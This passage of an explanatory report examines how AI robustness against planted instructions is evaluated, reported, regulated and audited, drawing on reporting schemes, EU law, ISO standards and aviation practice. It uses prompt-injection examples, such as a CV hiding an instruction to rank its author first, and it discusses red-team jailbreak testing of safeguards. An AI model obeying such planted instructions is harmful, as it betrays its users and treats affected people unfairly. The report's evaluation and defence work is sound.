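| STREAM (2025) | Chemical and biological tests in developers' reports | 28 criteria, from the threat model to what would prove the conclusion wrong |
| REFORMS (2024) | Research that uses machine learning | Clear descriptions of models, data, code and procedures |
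| VERSIO-AI (2026) | Academic tests of named language models | 13 items about the model's version and settings |
| Evaluation Cards (2026) | Published benchmark results of any kind | 28 fields, which software fills in mostly from existing sources |

As far as is publicly known, the first is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The network's guidance from July still links to the January text. According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft focuses on what models can do, but includes a note that many of its practices also suit properties such as robustness. The researchers object that it covers too little about whether a system behaves the same way from run to run, and want reports to include the variation between runs on each task.

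The network's guidance is more detailed but leaves out what the document assistant's developer needs most. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), an Australian government page, lists the intended readers as outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance excludes red-team testing of safeguards, tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. A report on the assistant involves all three, so a developer could follow the guidance in full and still not say whether the attacks were adaptive.

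STREAM comes closest to the list in this section. It covers the threat model, the active safeguards, the effort testers put into getting past them, the judge, ablations and the number of runs. A reader can grade a report by giving each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. Information counts only if it appears in the report itself, which stops developers from scattering it across several papers. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that the grade measures the quality of the reporting, so a developer who fully discloses a worthless test can score full marks.

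REFORMS, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, is one of the older general standards for machine learning research. The two newest schemes came with large audits. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, propose VERSIO-AI for studies that test an existing language model on a practical task, such as diagnosing patients, because medical reporting standards don't fit such studies. Evaluators rarely fill in new forms, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, present software that collects published results and marks what is missing, without giving grades. It also traces each score to its source. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to one company's run of MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

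These reporting schemes include little on ablations or coverage. STREAM has a criterion for ablations but none for coverage as a measured share. The network tells evaluators to consider how well a benchmark covers the relevant tasks, but doesn't ask for a figure or discuss ablations. The NIST draft mentions sensitivity analyses, which vary conditions such as prompt wording and so resemble ablations of the test rather than of the system. The item groups in Evaluation Cards include neither ablations nor coverage. A developer who wants to report either one properly will have to go beyond any of these schemes.

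### What published results leave out

Miller observed in 2024 that developers commonly print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead is statistically significant. More recent audits suggest that reports often leave out basic facts too.

Reuel and colleagues applied their software to 101,955 results for 5,816 models, grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, they looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's answer. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and both were always missing. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, there were results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the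 outsiders' contained 16.6 per cent of them on average.

The audit's second main finding was that documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7 per cent complete, or three of 28 fields, but this probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. Many of the fields come from standard descriptions of benchmarks, and Reuel and colleagues could match such a description to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had none. Its makers may have published a thorough paper that nobody had converted into the required format. The missing settings call for similar caution because many results came from leaderboards, which may omit settings that appear elsewhere, though a buyer who starts from the leaderboard still won't see them.

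Independent confirmation was rare, as 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Scores differed by more than a 5 per cent threshold in 94 of the 181 groups (51.9 per cent) where several organisations had reported the same metric. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these disagreements may be noise, but a rate above half is a good reason not to rely on a single report. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark.

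Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers, identifying 18,574 from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. Of the papers on reasoning models that they examined in full text, 21.2 per cent reported whether reasoning was on or off. Given the Grok 4.1 Fast results, a robustness figure reported without this setting is hard to take seriously. Only 18.4 per cent of full texts gave the date of the tests. After correction for classification errors, 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

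Gringras and Salahshoor's main finding is that papers test outdated models. They measured each model's distance from the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence because they had to estimate when most papers ran their tests. In the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Estimated dates could have inflated the larger figure, or researchers careful enough to give a date may also choose newer models.

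When a paper tests only old models, readers can't tell whether newer ones would have given different results. Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that they would have, and an old model isn't necessarily less robust than a new one. A finding that "AI assistants obey planted instructions", from tests on a cheap model with reasoning off, is little evidence of whether a current product obeys them.

### An exemplary system card, judged as a robustness report

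Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample passages for the card of an invented model, Apex 2.7, to illustrate exemplary reporting. These passages are therefore a demanding test of whether good disclosure about dangerous capabilities is also good disclosure about robustness.

| What the card states | What it leaves out | What a reader can't conclude |
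|---|---|---|
| The testers used a near-final model without safeguards and the released model with them, each with a date | The versions of the individual safeguards | Whether the result still holds after an update to the content filter |
| The safeguards are refusal training, a filter that blocks certain keywords, and training that removes dangerous knowledge | Results with each one switched off | Which safeguard does the work |
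| Testers used 47 jailbreaks, 39 ways round filters and 3 ways to recover removed knowledge, developed in 240 person-hours | How many of them worked, and how many tries each question got | How often an attacker would succeed |
| One test had a high refusal rate, so the team spent 12 more hours on it | The number of questions refused | Whether a low score reflects ignorance or refusal |
| The released model scored 47.3 per cent, with an interval from 42.1 to 52.5 | The score of the model without safeguards on the same test | How much protection the safeguards give |

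Most of these gaps are reasonable because the card is meant to show what the model could do for a determined user, and testers use the attacks to get past the safeguards and measure the knowledge behind them. In a robustness report, the success of those attacks is the result. The 240 hours would show how hard the team tried, but without the number of successes, a reader couldn't tell whether the system failed on the first afternoon or never failed at all.

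The missing comparison in the last row matters too, because safeguards don't always lower a test score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. They suggest that training the second version to answer everything may also have made it less capable. A reader who saw only one of the two scores would have assumed that the version without safeguards scored higher.

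The sample passages are also slightly inconsistent. In one, all the statistics come from ten complete runs, but the ablation table gives the same score and interval for a mean of five runs. This doesn't matter here because the model is fictional. In a real card, readers couldn't tell how many runs the interval was based on unless the developer had published the results of each run.

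## What do laws, standards and auditors require as proof of robustness?

Reporting schemes such as STREAM and NIST's draft are voluntary. In the European Union, some developers have a legal duty to make their systems robust, but the law gives little guidance on how to prove that they have. Standards bodies and auditors are still working out the details.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). Others have sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III). The document assistant, an ordinary office tool, would probably be in neither group. But it would be high-risk if the developer sold it to employers for ranking job applicants. An applicant could then hide an instruction in their CV to rank them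 first.

*Article 15* of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. The article uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers attacks, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. The instruction in the CV falls under cybersecurity, so a developer who tested only what the Act calls robustness would not test for it.

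Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a test suite, coverage level, ablation or pass mark, so developers can choose how to test their systems. It does require the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested it.

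*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which gives a buyer no way to compare two products. Suppose one CV-ranking system follows 1 per cent of planted instructions from an old collection, and another follows 8 per cent under an adaptive attack. The second may well be more robust, but Article 15 is not specific enough to determine whether either meets the required level.

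A checklist can confirm that a developer tested for robustness without showing that the tests were strong. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the EU AI Act into yes-or-no questions. One is whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A developer who had run 300 weak attacks could truthfully answer yes.

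Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider who breaches these duties may face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance before selling them, so a regulator may not examine the evidence until something has gone wrong.

These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the original start dates, which were August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

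Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. A developer who follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. But the two bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the standard on accuracy and robustness was still a draft when the Commission proposed the delay that November. Without a standard, developers have to choose their own evidence and justify the choice.

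### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models and test them against attacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help developers comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for evaluations with three properties in Appendix 3 of its safety chapter. It defines these properties in its glossary and gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate each.

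| Property | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test setting | Large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, test data kept out of training, repeated runs under varied conditions |
| External validity | The result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test setting differs from real use and how diverse it is |
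| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Reproduction by independent parties, or data and code released securely to the EU's AI Office |

A test can have two of these properties and lack the third. If the document assistant's developer wrote all 300 test documents from one template, outsiders could rerun the test and get the same score, and the score could be accurate for those documents. But the score would be a poor predictor of how well the assistant works in an office.

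The Code does not set a coverage level or require an ablation. Its closest equivalent to coverage is the diversity of the test setting, for which it sets no percentage. Its closest equivalent to an ablation is an example of internal validity that suggests rerunning an evaluation with safeguards of different strengths. Under the Code, evaluation teams should also have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A team with that access could measure the combined effect of the safeguards, but not the effect of each one.

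The Code is more specific about attacks, requiring developers to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The more a developer relies on those safeguards in deciding to accept a risk, the more thorough the testing must be. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. If those people would revise their attacks after each refusal, running an old set of prompts once would be hard to defend as sufficient.

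Developers who follow the Code must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also forbids developers to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which reduces the risk that hidden test items leak when an outsider runs them on the developer's servers.

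A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify for the second exemption, the new model can score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant light-weight benchmarks. A low score helps the model qualify because these benchmarks measure potentially dangerous capabilities. They provide little evidence about its safeguards, so the Code also requires, among other things, that the developer knows of no difference in safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

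### Which ISO/IEC documents list neuron coverage

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have published two documents on the robustness of neural networks and two on AI testing more generally. They differ in force, since a technical report (TR) only gives information while a technical specification (TS) can contain requirements. Developers have to follow any of these documents only if a law or contract requires it.

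| Document | Subject | Does it list neuron coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 (2021) | Statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess a neural network's robustness | It is not one of these three groups of methods |
| 24029-2 (2023) | Mathematical proof of robustness | Its subject is proof, not coverage |
| TR 29119-11 (2020) | Guidelines on testing AI-based systems | Yes, with five related measures |
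| TS 42119-2 (2025) | How to apply general software-testing standards to AI | Its contents list has an entry for "specialist test coverage measures" but doesn't name them |

The third document, ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), is the clearest case. The contents list from DIN, the German standards body, includes neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. The entries closest to ablation are A/B testing and back-to-back testing, which both compare two versions of a system. A developer could use either to compare the assistant with and without a filter, but neither method requires the versions to differ in only one part.

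The report's terms can mislead. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy that reviewed it, the report treats a neuron as active if its output is above zero. Researchers usually use "neuron coverage" for a measure with a threshold that the tester chooses, which is closer to the report's "threshold coverage". The consultancy points out that the zero rule doesn't work for sigmoid neurons, because their output is always above zero.

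The Johner Institute also criticises the report for not explaining how valid its measures are. This omission matters because Harel-Canada and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues, published their negative results on neuron coverage in the same year, 2020. A developer can cite the ISO/IEC report to show that neuron coverage is a recognised measure, but not to show that high coverage means the model is robust.

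The newest document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has developers identify what could go wrong with a system and then choose suitable tests, which may include checks on the data and the model. For the document assistant, this should lead to tests for planted instructions. Another part of the same series gives guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Starting from risks is better than starting from a list of neuron measures, though the developer still has to decide how many attacks to run and how many failures to accept.

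### Aviation's fixed coverage levels

In aviation, the software standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) sets fixed requirements for structural coverage based on how bad the consequences of a software failure could be.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Required structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and modified condition/decision coverage |
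| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |

Engineers first write tests from the software's requirements, and only then measure which code those tests ran. If some code never ran, they have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or left out a requirement, or the code may be there by mistake. The coverage figure is useful because engineers can find the reason for each gap.

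Aviation relies on this kind of evidence partly because testing alone could never be enough. For large airliners, regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this for a single component would take about 3 billion failure-free hours of representative testing. DO-178C therefore requires evidence that the developers specified, built, reviewed and tested the software as rigorously as the danger warrants, rather than a measured failure rate.

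The code coverage requirement doesn't carry over to a neural network, because a single input usually runs nearly all of its code. Counting the neurons that tests activate doesn't help much, because nobody writes requirements for individual neurons. If no test pushes a neuron past its activation threshold, an engineer can't tell whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the neuron is useless. A regulator who demanded 90 per cent neuron coverage would also have to set that threshold.

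The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Under this proposal, a company building a camera system that helps pilots find the runway would have to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as runway types, weather, light and distance. It would have to show that its training and test data represent those conditions, and estimate how well performance on the data will carry over to new images. It would then check that small changes in the image don't cause large changes in the output, and test the system in adverse conditions.

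This approach still uses coverage, but measures it over operating conditions and data rather than neurons. If there is a gap, such as no wet runways at dusk in the data, the company can collect the missing data or exclude those conditions from the system's approved use. The ordinary software that runs the network still has to meet the usual aviation rules.

### An assurance case for the document assistant

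When no rule specifies in advance what evidence is needed, a developer has to argue that the evidence is enough. An assurance case is a structured argument that states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, explains why together they support the main one, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is about safety. Offshore oil platforms in British waters have needed a safety case since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

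The main claim for the document assistant might be that version 2.1 carries out a planted instruction in no more than 1 per cent of cases, even if the attacker can try 100 drafts. The developer could support it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The test cases represent the documents and attacks that customers will face | The threat model, a comparison with real customer documents, and the coverage grid with its empty cells explained |
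| 2. The attacker succeeds in no more than 1 per cent of the test population | The score on the fixed suite of 300 documents, and an adaptive round on 30 randomly chosen cases |
| 3. The measurements are sound | People's check of the judge, and a run of the same attacks on an undefended model |
| 4. Customers get the system that the developer tested | Version records, and a rerun of the fixed suite after every update |
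| 5. The assistant keeps most of its protection if one safeguard stops working | Ablations that switch off each safeguard in turn and attack the assistant afresh |

Together, the first four claims support the main one. If the cases are representative, the attacker rarely succeeds in them, the measurements are sound and customers have the same system, then the attacker should rarely succeed against customers. The fifth supports a separate claim about resilience, which the developer might add because filters sometimes crash. To support that claim, the developer should leave the remaining safeguards as they are.

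Even if the assistant resists every attack in both rounds, claim 2 remains unsupported, because 30 adaptive trials without a successful attack only rule out a success rate above about 10 per cent. The 300 fixed documents don't help because their attacks didn't respond to the assistant's defences. To support the 1 per cent figure, the developer would need 299 random cases without a successful attack, which could take up to 29,900 runs at 100 drafts each. Otherwise, the developer could weaken the claim to 10 per cent. Higher coverage would strengthen claim 1 but wouldn't help with claim 2.

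A reviewer can also challenge whether the evidence supports the claims, for example by pointing out that attackers now hide instructions in images, which the grid leaves out. The developer would then have to test images, exclude them from the claim or block them in the product.

An objection to assurance cases is that the developer who writes the argument already believes its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers.

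Fixed coverage levels are less open to this problem because an inspector can check them without judging an argument. But they are useful only if the coverage measure gives engineers information about the system, and neuron coverage has not been shown to do so. For learned systems, an assurance case reviewed by someone with no stake in the outcome seems better. Regulators could still add a few fixed minimums, such as testing with an adaptive attack and a stated number of independent test cases.

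### What practitioners think an audit should include

In an audit, somebody judges such an argument. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish an audit from a test, which only produces observations. An auditor has to decide whether the observations adequately support a particular claim, and say where that support ends.

In a study from October 2026, researchers tried to establish what such an audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and drew 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20 per cent were "agree" or "strongly agree".

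After the survey, the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. Auditors must identify the outside components that the system depends on and say how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. This would matter if the document assistant ran on another company's model, because the supplier could update the model and change how version 2.1 behaves after the developer had tested it thoroughly.

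None of the 44 requirements mentions neuron coverage or ablations by name. One requires data that cover the relevant people, scenarios and operating conditions, and 85.94 per cent of practitioners agreed with it. Others require auditors to check whether a protective measure reduces the problem it is meant to solve, in one case by comparing the system before and after the measure. Owotogbe and colleagues also advise standards bodies against prescribing a single test, metric or threshold, because suitable choices depend on the system and its use.

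The agreement figure measures support for the requirements. As Owotogbe and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that audits that follow them find more faults or reach better conclusions. It is also weaker evidence of support than it looks. The researchers invited 1,720 people and kept 128 of the 143 responses they received. About four in five of those 128 respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, and only 42 had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment itself. More experienced auditors might have objected to requirements that sound sensible but are hard to carry out.

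The ratings also don't help an auditor set priorities. Agreement ranged only from 71.88 to 88.28 per cent, and respondents could agree that an audit should do one more thing without giving up another. Making audit tools compatible with the system's infrastructure got the highest rating, while independent review got 75.78 per cent, but this doesn't show that compatible software matters more than an independent auditor. A survey that asked respondents to divide a fixed number of audit hours among the requirements would have revealed more about what they valued.

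To find out whether the requirements work, Owotogbe and colleagues propose using them in real audits and having several auditors assess the same system with and without them. Researchers could also plant known weaknesses in that system, such as a filter that ignores spreadsheet comments, and count how many the auditors find in each case.
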